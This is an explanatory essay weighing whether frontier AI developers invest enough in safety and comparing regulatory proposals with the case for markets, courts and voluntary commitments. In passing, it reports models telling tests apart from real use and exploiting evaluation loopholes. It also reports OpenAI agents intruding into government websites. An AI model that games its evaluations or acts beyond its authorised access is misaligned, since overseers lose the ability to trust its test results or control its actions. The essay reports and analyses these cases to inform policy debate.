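# Whether frontier AI developers do enough about safety, and the case for regulating them

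## Frontier developers, safety work and the choice about regulation

Frontier AI developers are companies that train frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. The same abilities could do serious damage if a criminal used them, or if a model behaved in ways its developer did not intend. Critics and some of the companies' own leaders say the developers put too little into preventing such damage compared with what they put into making the models more capable. People who share this complaint disagree about the remedy. Some want legal duties for the largest developers, while others think that even much more safety work will fail unless the models improve more slowly. Opponents of both positions think markets, courts and voluntary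 commitments will work better than new rules.

Three companies lead the field at the end of 2026: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. It is less clear which other companies belong in the group. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, the US government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has agreements to examine new models before release from those three companies, Microsoft, and Elon Musk's xAI. A longer list is the sixteen companies, including IBM and Samsung Electronics, that signed safety commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

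Membership can change because the word "frontier" is relative. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model that met this definition in 2024 may well not meet it today, even though its capabilities haven't changed. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early and detailed proposal for government rules, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) instead defined a frontier model as one capable enough that it could have abilities that threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Since nobody can reliably predict which models will have such abilities, they suggested starting with models that advance the state of the art, which makes the two definitions similar in practice. They also conceded that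 their wording was too imprecise for a statute.

### Who trains, who builds and who uses

Most companies that sell products with AI in them have never trained a frontier model. For example, a small firm might sell dental clinics an assistant for booking appointments. The firm pays a developer such as OpenAI for access to a model through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another) and builds its own software around the model. A patient who messages the assistant to move a check-up is the user.

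The developer chooses what the model learns from, which requests it should refuse, what tests to run and whether to release it. The booking firm chooses the job and which clinic records the model can reach, and the patient chooses what to type. Neither the firm nor the patient can inspect how the developer trained the model, so a dangerous flaw from training passes into the booking assistant and every other product built on the same model. Anderljung and colleagues described this path from developer to "downstream" applications, and noted that some of these may be in sectors where a failure can kill.

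One company can hold more than one of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models, sells other businesses access to them and runs ChatGPT for the public. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model produces, anyone with suitable computers can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

The rules that the leading companies ask for would apply to developers. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wants safety requirements for "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, but not for startups, small developers or researchers far from it. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis, would likewise exempt any model that falls short of the frontier on a regularly updated set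 of benchmarks.

### Capability work, safety work and compute

Capability work is research and computing aimed at making models able to do more. For example, a developer does capability work when it trains an email assistant that drafts replies on request to handle a whole inbox unaided. Safety work is research, testing, monitoring and security aimed at preventing serious harm from models, whether through misuse or the model's own behaviour. A small, everyday example is checking whether the email assistant would follow a stranger's message telling it to forward its owner's passwords.

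Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, study and run models. Summarising a long message for a user takes chips in a data centre a moment, while training the model takes a vast number of those chips weeks or months. Capability work and safety work use the same chips, and often the same people, so the argument about safety is partly about how developers divide these resources between the two.

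Lehane describes two safety measures that OpenAI introduced for its Astra model. The company monitors everything the model does during a task, including its written reasoning. It also requires a check of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) before deploying it more widely among its own staff. Developers set out measures like these in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts.

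The two kinds of work sometimes overlap. OpenAI wants to build automated researchers that would advance "both deep learning and alignment", in Lehane's words, and the money spent on building them could be counted as either. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell. Any figure for a company's safety spending therefore depends on how such work is classified.

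### The harms at issue

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposes compulsory testing for four dangers. Most of the other proposals are broadly similar.

- Cyberattack: a model that finds flaws in software can help an intruder to break into banks, hospitals or power grids, and Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company released only in restricted form in April 2026, can find thousands of such flaws across the major operating systems by itself.
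- Biological weapons: a model could guide people without training through steps that used to need an expert, and several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule this out.
- Loss of control: an AI system could pursue ends that its operators never intended, in circumstances where they can no longer correct it or shut it down.
- Automated AI research: AI systems that do the work of AI researchers could bring on the other three dangers sooner, and leave less time to prepare for them.

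The evidence is stronger for some of these dangers than for others. Amodei says that the threat to computer security is already here, that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous systems are a little further off. On automated research, Lehane reports that AI agents can now do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, but adds that self-improvement by AI systems without human direction "is not happening today". Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed.

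People also complain about AI's role in job losses, fraud and discrimination, and about chatbots' effects on teenagers. Some laws address these problems too, but the dispute over frontier developers is mostly about the rarer and larger harms described above.

### What "adequate" can mean

Two people can agree on every fact about a developer and still disagree about whether its safety work is adequate, because "adequate" has at least three senses.

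Doing "enough" about safety can mean putting enough effort into it. The Seoul signatories promised to assign "sufficient resources" to meeting their commitments, and Hassabis lists sufficient resources for safety and security research among the good practices of a frontier laboratory. Anyone who uses "enough" this way will want to know how much money, how many staff and what share of its compute a developer devotes to safety.

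A developer's safety work can also be judged by how carefully it makes decisions, even if harm follows. In September 2026, US senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, an obligation lawyers call a duty of care, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Judging a developer by this standard means asking what it knew when it released a model, which tests it had run, and whether it acted on the results.

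The most demanding sense of "enough" concerns the risk that remains after precautions. At Seoul, the companies agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also agreed to continue developing or deploying a model only if "residual risks would stay below the thresholds", and in the extreme case to stop. Amodei's comparison with aircraft also fits this sense, since an airliner that fails its safety tests stays on the ground regardless of how much its maker spent or how conscientious the engineers were.

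A developer can do well by one measure of safety and badly by another. A company might spend heavily on safety research and then rush to release a model because a rival had just released one. Another might take every known precaution and still leave a large risk that no one yet knows how to reduce. People who want slower capability development are often unmoved by news of bigger safety budgets because they are asking about this remaining risk.

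That risk is also the hardest of the three to establish. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Companies also decide how much safety is enough, because the Seoul commitments let them set their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to this kind of arrangement in a letter to the US Senate (ARI, 2026), signed together with Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and others. The signatories want the government to set binding standards because, they argue, technology companies have shown they cannot be left to write the rules for their own products.

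### What the law already covers

"Leaving the sector alone" means having no special rules for frontier developers, who would still be subject to the same general law as any other business. Under contract law, the booking firm could sue a developer that failed to deliver the service it had promised. Under tort law, which covers civil wrongs, people could claim damages if they could prove that a company's carelessness had injured them. Criminal law would still apply to anyone who used a model to break into a bank, and to a company officer who lied to investors about a model's dangers. Anderljung and colleagues thought existing laws should already cover a person who deliberately builds a narrow AI tool for designing poisons.

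It is less certain how far contract, tort and criminal law reach when a model harms a stranger through an action that nobody intended. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a draft federal bill of December 2026, would make developers liable for such actions. This suggests that the bill's sponsors do not trust courts to impose that liability under existing law. Existing laws also mostly apply after something has gone wrong, whereas the proposed regulation would make a developer test, disclose or wait for permission beforehand.

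In the United States, leaving the sector alone would now mean undoing existing laws. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier developers, and the Trump administration has asked Congress for a light national framework that would override such state laws. But the administration has been less hands-off than that request implies. In June 2026, according to CSIS, it used export controls to bar people who are not US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that officials privately admit a total hands-off approach is untenable.

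### From the 2023 proposal to the requests of 2026

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed that governments set safety standards for frontier models, require developers to report to a regulator and enforce compliance, possibly through licences. In May 2024 companies at the AI Seoul Summit promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep within limits. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that much of the industry had opposed. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a lighter bill by the same state senator that requires developers to disclose their basic precautions. Between June and September 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each called for federal rules that would go beyond disclosure and bind them, either immediately or eventually.

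This was partly a return to an old position for OpenAI, which had openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023. Amodei explains Anthropic's change by saying that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could say what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. He says Anthropic therefore backed disclosure first, and concluded after Mythos that the time for "more serious and binding regulation" had come.

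Constantin (2026) compared the three companies' plans in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* and found that all want independent outsiders to test frontier models before release and a single US-led body to set the standards. They disagree about how much power the government should hold. Amodei wants a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with authority to block a release. Hassabis prefers something closer to the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal oversight. Testing would be voluntary at first and become a condition of release in the US market once the tests had been shown to work. OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory requirements that depend on what a model can do. Each company is asking for rules it could accept, so their agreement is better evidence that the risks are real than that any one of these designs would work.

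Congress had not acted by early December 2026. The three proposed bills would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest, in part because it is the only one that would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after eighteen months.

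## The case for legal duties on the largest developers

Supporters of legal duties include executives of the companies concerned as well as advocacy groups, and few of them set out their reasoning in full. Put together from their writings, the argument has five premises:

1. Frontier models can cause severe harm to people who never chose the risk.
2. A developer has weaker reasons than society has to prevent that harm.
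3. Developers' effort to prevent it does in fact fall short.
4. The danger, and the means to reduce it, sit in a few firms.
5. A legal duty on those firms would raise their effort at an acceptable cost.

Supporters conclude that governments should place legal duties on these few companies, and not on everyone who builds on or uses AI.

### From harm to strangers to a shortfall in safety

*The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. Most of the victims would be strangers to the developer. A patient in a hospital whose computers fail after an AI-assisted break-in has no contract with the company that trained the model, and probably doesn't know which company it was. Economists call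 such a cost an externality because it falls on people who neither choose the activity nor profit from it.

Externalities, or harms that fall on others, weaken a developer's motive to take care. Suppose a precaution would cost a developer $50 million. It would save the developer $20 million in expected losses, such as those from lawsuits and departing customers, and save other people $200 million. Society as a whole, including the developer, would gain $170 million, but the developer would lose $30 million. Bengio and colleagues think that real AI markets may have this problem, and that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may also lose ground to faster rivals.

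Managers with a weak motive to take a precaution may take it anyway, so supporters of legal duties need evidence that developers' efforts fall short. Some of it comes from the developers themselves. Hassabis is confident that the industry can deal with the technical risks if it gives itself "the time and space" to do so, but writes that "as a field and as a wider society, we aren't doing that". His admission is about haste more than budgets. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI more pointedly accuses each of the three leading developers of having "walked back or worked around its own safety commitments" within two years.

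Some supporters rely on the weaker claim that outsiders cannot tell how much the companies do. In its letter to the Senate, ARI complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what the models can do or whether companies keep their own commitments. A government can require test flights without first proving that an aircraft maker is careless. The same reasoning would support compulsory inspection of AI developers, though it would not show that they should spend more on safety.

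### Why a shortfall is not yet a reason for a law

Harm to strangers, weak incentives and too little effort would together show that something is wrong, but not that a law could fix it. In the example above, suppose a law forces the developer to take the precaution but adds $100 million in paperwork and delayed products. Society still comes out $70 million ahead. If the added costs reach $250 million, the law does more harm than good, even though the developer was doing too little. A law could also require a report on the precaution without getting the developer to take it. The argument that governments should regulate developers because they do too little therefore depends on the premise that a legal duty would raise effort at an acceptable cost.

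Supporters defend that premise mostly by analogy. ARI's president, Carson (2026), in *The people building the most powerful AI*, points out that airlines and banks must report serious incidents to the authorities. He wants frontier developers to do the same, even for incidents during internal training and testing, and he wants auditors to have guaranteed access. His example is a cyberattack that OpenAI's own models carried out in the summer of 2026, after which OpenAI decided what the outside investigation could cover. A reporting duty would plausibly bring out facts that companies might otherwise keep to themselves, and at little cost. The analogy gives less support to heavier duties, such as proving a model safe before release, which cost more and depend on tests that developers and regulators are still working out.

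The costs may also fall on people other than developers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation that favours special rules for frontier systems, notes that users may capture most of the economic value of AI. If so, a rule that delays a model also deprives its users of some of that value. The study also warns that companies may leave the British market if Britain imposes requirements they don't already meet.

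A legal duty on developers can also change how much other companies invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a mathematical model of firms that build products on a provider's language model. In the paper's model, the firms invest less in safety as the provider invests more, so a legal minimum on the provider's investment leads them to cut some of their own. Whether the minimum helps on balance depends partly on how strongly the firms compete.

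If the danger comes from a few firms, those firms should bear the duty. Requiring a firm that sells booking assistants to dentists to test for biological-weapons knowledge would cost money and prevent very little, whereas a single test by the model's developer would cover every product built on it. Anderljung and colleagues add that training an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running a finished one cost vastly less. Far more people could therefore misuse a dangerous model than could make one, and a regulator could more easily supervise the makers.

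However, no developer keeps a capability to itself for long. Anderljung and colleagues cite LLaMa, whose weights Meta shared only with approved researchers in 2023. Within a week, the weights were on several public websites. They also estimate that DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. They write that if millions of people could afford to create frontier models, governments might need to put more effort into regulating use and defending against attacks. Duties on a few firms can give society time to prepare for a dangerous capability, but they probably can't contain it permanently.

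### The early statement of 2023

Anderljung and colleagues made many of these arguments before any developer had published a detailed plan for federal law. Most AI rules at the time applied to particular settings, such as policing or critical infrastructure, and the team argued that such rules would miss some of the gravest risks because of three features of frontier models. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, and sometimes users discover them only after release. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse, since people keep finding ways around the safeguards. Models also spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft, and may reach criminals and hostile governments that no regulator can control. The team concluded that regulation had to begin during development.

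Under one proposal, developers would assess each model for dangerous abilities and for how reliably it does what its developer and users intend. Outside experts would also test it, and the results would determine how the developer could release it. A chatbot that answers school biology questions would need no special restrictions. An assistant that can help create vaccines, but can also predict which pathogens would escape them, might be released with safeguards such as identity checks on customers. If a model could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture by itself, the developer should withhold it and consider deleting it. Developers would repeat the assessment after release, because users find new ways to get more out of a model.

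The paper argued that self-regulation was "unlikely to provide sufficient protection", and discussed fines, licences and publicly naming offenders. It favoured reserving licences for the riskiest activities, and warned that requiring them for the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the danger justified. But it saw a case for licensing development as well as release, because thieves can steal a model before its launch and companies use models internally. It compared this with the special certificate that experimental aircraft need in the United States.

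The paper is much stronger on the danger than on the cost of regulation. Its authors believed only "tentatively" that their approach could support useful innovation, and they did not estimate its cost. They also worried that licences could concentrate power in the licensed companies, that governments could abuse their control over AI, and that regulators who depend on industry experts could come to favour the industry.

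### Amodei's move from disclosure to testing

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei takes the usual objections to regulation seriously. He notes that regulators often lack the information they need, a point he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He uses Anthropic's own safety framework to illustrate the danger of early rules. A company that commits itself to a rigid list of requirements, he writes, may well find that trivial items consume "95% of our compliance efforts" while some of the largest risks never made the list. Statutes are much harder to change than a company's own policy.

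Anthropic supported disclosure laws, such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, as an interim step, since lawmakers could later use the disclosures to write narrower rules. It supported requirements beyond disclosure only after Mythos.

Mythos is good evidence for binding rules on cybersecurity. It is weaker evidence for the rest of Amodei's proposal, because he says only that serious biological and autonomy risks may come soon. His old objection to regulating early therefore still carries some weight for those risks. A testing requirement partly answers that objection if the law lets the regulator revise the tests, because tests can supply information that regulators lack.

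Amodei extends his comparison with aircraft to cars and drugs, which are "essential to the modern economy, but capable of killing large numbers of people". He would require testing for models above a compute threshold and let the government block or reverse a release. This goes well beyond President Trump's June 2026 executive order, which only invites companies to submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, as the law firm King & Spalding explains in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

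Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover any company that trains models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company would have to test its own models and publish a risk report at least every six months. It would also have to hire an independent evaluator, who would see the full report, question the company and publish a review.

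A government agency could act if the company skipped one of these steps, or if the evaluator lacked the independence, skill, time or access to do the job properly. It could also act if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Its remedies would range from fines to a ban on further releases, and in extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use.

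This agency could be weaker than the comparison with aviation suggests. Anthropic lists several options for its power to block releases. One would require the agency to go to court, and another would prevent it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. These limits would protect companies from political favouritism, which Amodei's essay also warns against. But if government experts believed that both the company and its evaluator had missed a danger, they might have no power to stop the release. Anthropic concedes that a mature body of independent evaluators does not yet exist, so the first regulators would have to develop their methods while using them.

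### Where the developers' plans divide

The plans from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all support outside testing and American leadership. They would also have evaluators look for cyber and biological dangers and for signs that a model could escape human control, and would exempt startups that work well below the frontier. The plans differ on who may stop a release.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
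|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer and an independent evaluator, perhaps later a government agency | CAISI, the government's testing office | A new standards body, funded mostly by industry |
| Is testing compulsory? | Yes | Yes, once CAISI has the expertise and staff | Not at first, but later for release in the US |
| Who can stop a release? | A government agency, possibly only through a court | Only the developer | The standards body, once its tests are compulsory |
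| What happens to state laws? | They stand unless Congress passes something at least as strong | Federal law overrides those on the same risks | Hassabis does not discuss them |

OpenAI set out its position in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models and recommend changes, but its role is "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The proposal protects companies from an understaffed office that takes months over each model, but a company could also lawfully release a model after a damning evaluation. It would then face public criticism, and perhaps lawsuits if the model did harm.

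A month later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called in the *Financial Times* for an international forum to set standards and assess risks. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would make the technology available to countries and companies that "follow the rules". It would also guard against "the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing", a concern close to the premise that developers have weaker reasons than society to prevent harm. Axios reported that all three companies want bodies that can limit access to dangerous models. Altman's forum fits that description better than OpenAI's domestic plan, which gives no American agency the power to stop an OpenAI release. By September Lehane was asking governments to set common safety standards for when development should slow or stop, but he still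 pointed Congress to the June blueprint.

The standards body Hassabis proposes could eventually do more than CAISI would under OpenAI's plan or the agency would under Anthropic's, because he would let it coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. During the voluntary phase, companies would share models with it up to 30 days before release. He told Axios (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, that he wanted most of the board to be independent and the body to be operating before the end of the year.

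The brokerage regulator he takes as his model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that within three days Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such self-regulatory bodies. Unless Congress changed the law, a securities regulator might end up supervising tests for biological-weapons risk.

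ARI demands that government set and enforce standards, which rules out a purely advisory CAISI and any industry body that answers to no public authority. In August 2026 it complained that "no proposal on offer" required developers' safety practices to address the risks adequately. The complaint fits OpenAI's plan well but seems harsh on Anthropic's, under which an agency could act when an assessment finds a significant risk of catastrophe.

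### What the companies' requests are evidence of

The companies' requests are significant evidence of danger because the companies know their models better than outsiders do, and because they have reasons to avoid talk of catastrophe, which can frighten customers and help people who sue them. Lehane's statement that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" is awkward for a company to publish about itself. However, the people making these requests are a little less independent of one another than they seem, since Amodei thanks Carson, the president of ARI, in his essay for comments on a draft.

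The requests also suggest that the largest developers expect to be able to afford the rules they propose, but not that smaller competitors could. Some critics suspect that these developers want the rules because they would keep newcomers out. But a company that would like to be more careful, and fears that rivals would overtake it, has an honest reason to want rules that bind everyone. The request alone isn't enough to tell which motive a company has.

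A better test of a company's support for regulation is how far the proposed rule would change its own conduct. Much of OpenAI's blueprint would require what the company already did. The blueprint builds on three state laws that OpenAI had supported, and frontier developers were already giving CAISI access to models before release. Anthropic's proposal would let a government overrule the company on its most valuable decision, so Anthropic's support counts for more, although a company gives up little by supporting a power that doesn't yet exist.

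Actual bills are a harder test than essays, and the companies have agreed less on them. In September 2026, Gold and Wu (2026) described OpenAI as the most supportive of the Senate Commerce Committee's talks on a bipartisan bill in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*. Amodei has since gone further in his essays, but his proposals have had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

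Even sincere companies may design rules badly, or design them around their own strengths. In June 2026, AI executives offered to help the G7 governments set common standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised the governments to accept, provided that government and civil society help write the standards and that someone can enforce them.

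## The case for leaving the sector to markets, courts and voluntary commitments

Most opponents of new duties on frontier developers would keep the general law and enforce it more vigorously, and several ask Congress to pass statutes they favor. They disagree about how dangerous frontier models are, so their arguments are not all consistent with one another.

### Who opposes new duties

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the gravest dangers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and other earlier general-purpose technologies, which changed society gradually because businesses had to reorganise their work around them. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which a system acts against its developer's or user's intentions on a disastrous scale, a "speculative" risk. By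 this they mean that further research could show the true risk to be zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, but later measurements ruled out a collision.

Their main reason for doubt is that organisations do not trust a system with important decisions until it has done well on smaller ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws to do so, its owner would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory. This argument assumes that a system's behaviour in minor jobs predicts its behaviour in major ones. Bengio and colleagues' finding that models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use counts against that assumption. So does an incident reported in Görgen (2026): *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* says OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had intruded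 into websites of the US Commerce Department and the securities regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by models as an engineering problem, and expect AI to help detect it.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, favors a general rule he calls "permissionless innovation". He would let companies experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and would use targeted laws against abuses (R Street Institute, *The high price of regulating AI*). But his House testimony, *AI at a Crossroads* (Thierer, 2025), urged Congress to act promptly on a national framework.

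The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI start-ups, wants rules on how people use AI. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) sets out this position on behalf of "Little Tech", the firm's name for start-ups.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accepts that the dangers are real but distrusts the people who want to write the rules. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (2026), he writes that "AI needs guardrails" but compares the leading Silicon Valley developers to a cartel. He also opposes self-regulation. According to The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026), he said that "a small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be in charge of making AI safe.

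The Trump administration comes closer to leaving the sector alone. *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (Burke, 2026) summed up its stance on regulating AI as "don't do it". On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary 308-word agreement. It calls for advanced laboratories to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress.

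### Customers who pay for reliable models

Opponents of regulation argue that customers give developers strong reasons to prevent harm, while supporters assume that developers have weaker reasons than society does. A bank that loses money because a model misread its instructions can switch developers, so any developer that hopes to sell to banks will look for such mistakes even if no law requires it. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* adds that long-term investors want the same thing. The firm's funds run for 10 to 20 years, and it says that a boom in insecure or misleading products, followed by a bust, would be a failure.

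This reasoning is strongest when the person harmed is also the customer. It is much weaker for misuse, because a criminal may be satisfied with the product, while the victims are not customers and so cannot switch to a competitor.

Customers' demand for trustworthy products can also be a reason to regulate. The law professor Neil Richards, who testified to Congress in September 2025, argued that people adopt a new technology only once they trust it, and that law helps create that trust. If he is right, some rules would increase sales.

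### The race to the top and voluntary commitments

Developers compete for staff as well as customers, and Amodei thinks this competition spreads good safety practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the process a "Race to the Top". When it works through recruitment, it has four steps:

1. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and becomes known for it.
2. Some candidates accept jobs at Anthropic because of that practice.
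3. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic.
4. Once a few candidates have done so, the other companies become much more interested in the practice.

Amodei says the last step follows "almost without fail", and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it happens without central direction, and he thinks people underestimate it. But he admits there is a tension, because a company that leads the field influences its rivals more but also makes the whole field move faster.

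If the mechanism is as strong as Amodei says, developers may do more for safety than their immediate profits would suggest. His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he refers to the practice only as "X", so outsiders cannot check how many practices spread this way. A rival can also be interested in a practice without adopting it. The pressure comes from people whom every developer wants to hire, so it would probably weaken if AI systems took over much of their research.

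Amodei asks for legislation despite his confidence in the race to the top. He writes that a race to the bottom, driven by commercial competition, is also "very real", and that AI is now advancing so fast that developers need to slow down. The law he outlines would require risk assessments, testing and audits. Developers would have to give outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, nearly the same access as employees. The law would also limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves and regulate the overall pace of frontier development.

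Recruitment seems better suited to spreading the cheaper of these measures, such as publishing a risk report. A rival that holds back a profitable model gives up revenue and may lose customers to a third company.

Embedded evaluators are a partial success for the voluntary approach. Anthropic committed to them in autumn 2026, and Amodei says the White House accord then advocated similar steps for the whole industry. But Görgen points out that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but is less hopeful about the companies. He calls a contest for market share among a few unencumbered firms "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", and notes that Anthropic was winning that contest and preparing to sell shares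 to the public.

Voluntary governance can be stricter than a short list of promises. Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, favour technical standards that companies, users and other interested groups agree on in an open process. They call this a "second-best" approach, for a world where practical limits rule out ideal governance. A standard for protecting patient records, for example, could specify exactly what a developer must do and how to check it. A firm that sells booking assistants to dentists could then require compliance in its contract with the developer. That would give the standard some legal force, but only between those two companies.

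### Laws that already punish harm

Perault argues that lawmakers should regulate the use of AI rather than its development. He compares AI to a hammer. If someone attacks a neighbour with one, the courts punish the attacker, and no special law dictates how to make hammers. Similarly, fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster used a model. He proposes that governments train prosecutors who lack the technical skill to bring such cases. He adds that the communication protocols beneath websites and email never carried regulatory duties, although the law still applied to what people did online.

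Some of the existing laws that Thierer listed in his May 2025 testimony can be used against the maker of a product. He named the law on defective products, the power to order recalls, and common-law remedies, which include negligence claims.

Laws like these count against the premise that developers have too little reason to take care. In the earlier example, a precaution would have saved other people $200 million but left the developer $30 million worse off. If the developer expected to pay a little more than $30 million in damages for skipping the precaution, taking it would already be cheaper. A new legal duty would then add costs and no benefit.

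Perault's hammer analogy supports this argument less than Thierer's list does, because jailing a fraudster gives the developer of the model no reason to be more careful. Much therefore depends on whether courts would make developers pay damages. Narayanan and Kapoor see two limits to liability: the cause of a harm is often uncertain, and the fear of lawsuits can discourage useful technology. Even a16z wants the Justice Department to look for gaps in existing law and recommend ways to fill them.

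### What regulators can know in advance

Even if customers and courts give developers too little reason to take care, a regulator might make things worse, which casts doubt on the premise that a legal duty would help without unacceptable drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that rules based on predicted risks suit AI badly, because the risks are hard to identify before people use a system. Insurers can price the risk of car accidents from records of past ones, and poker players can calculate odds from a precise model, but there is no such record or model for AI catastrophes. Forecasters' estimates of their probability often differ by orders of magnitude.

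Regulators also have to sort uses of AI into categories, and may do it badly. A law that labels all AI in insurance "high-risk" could put software that reads scanned forms under the same rules as software that decides claims. Narayanan and Kapoor object on moral grounds too, because they think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

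They also dispute that a few developers hold most of the means of reducing the danger. A criminal who wants an employee's password might ask a model to summarise the employee's public posts, and then to write a persuasive email. Each request could come from an ordinary marketing department, so the model cannot detect the fraud. An email filter or better staff training might still stop the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience, which means preparing society to prevent, limit and recover from harm wherever it begins. Resilience against biological weapons would include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

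Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also for the Knight Institute. They accept that people will misuse AI, but set a high bar for what they call extraordinary intervention. A measure is more extraordinary if:

- it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened;
- it burdens people who would not be directly responsible for the harm;
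- it bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency order.

A ban on releasing a dangerous model would usually meet the first two conditions, but not the third if Congress had authorised it. Voluntary testing before release ranks low on their scale, and they think it could give defenders time to prepare. They also support transparency requirements, mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Their case against licences and release bans is therefore compatible with a disclosure law such as California's SB 53.

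The best historical example for opponents of regulation is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a way to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later officials undid these measures, and encryption now protects online banking. This shows that a government can misjudge a technology with both good and bad uses. It is weaker evidence about models that might help someone start a pandemic, because the harm from a mistake could be far greater.

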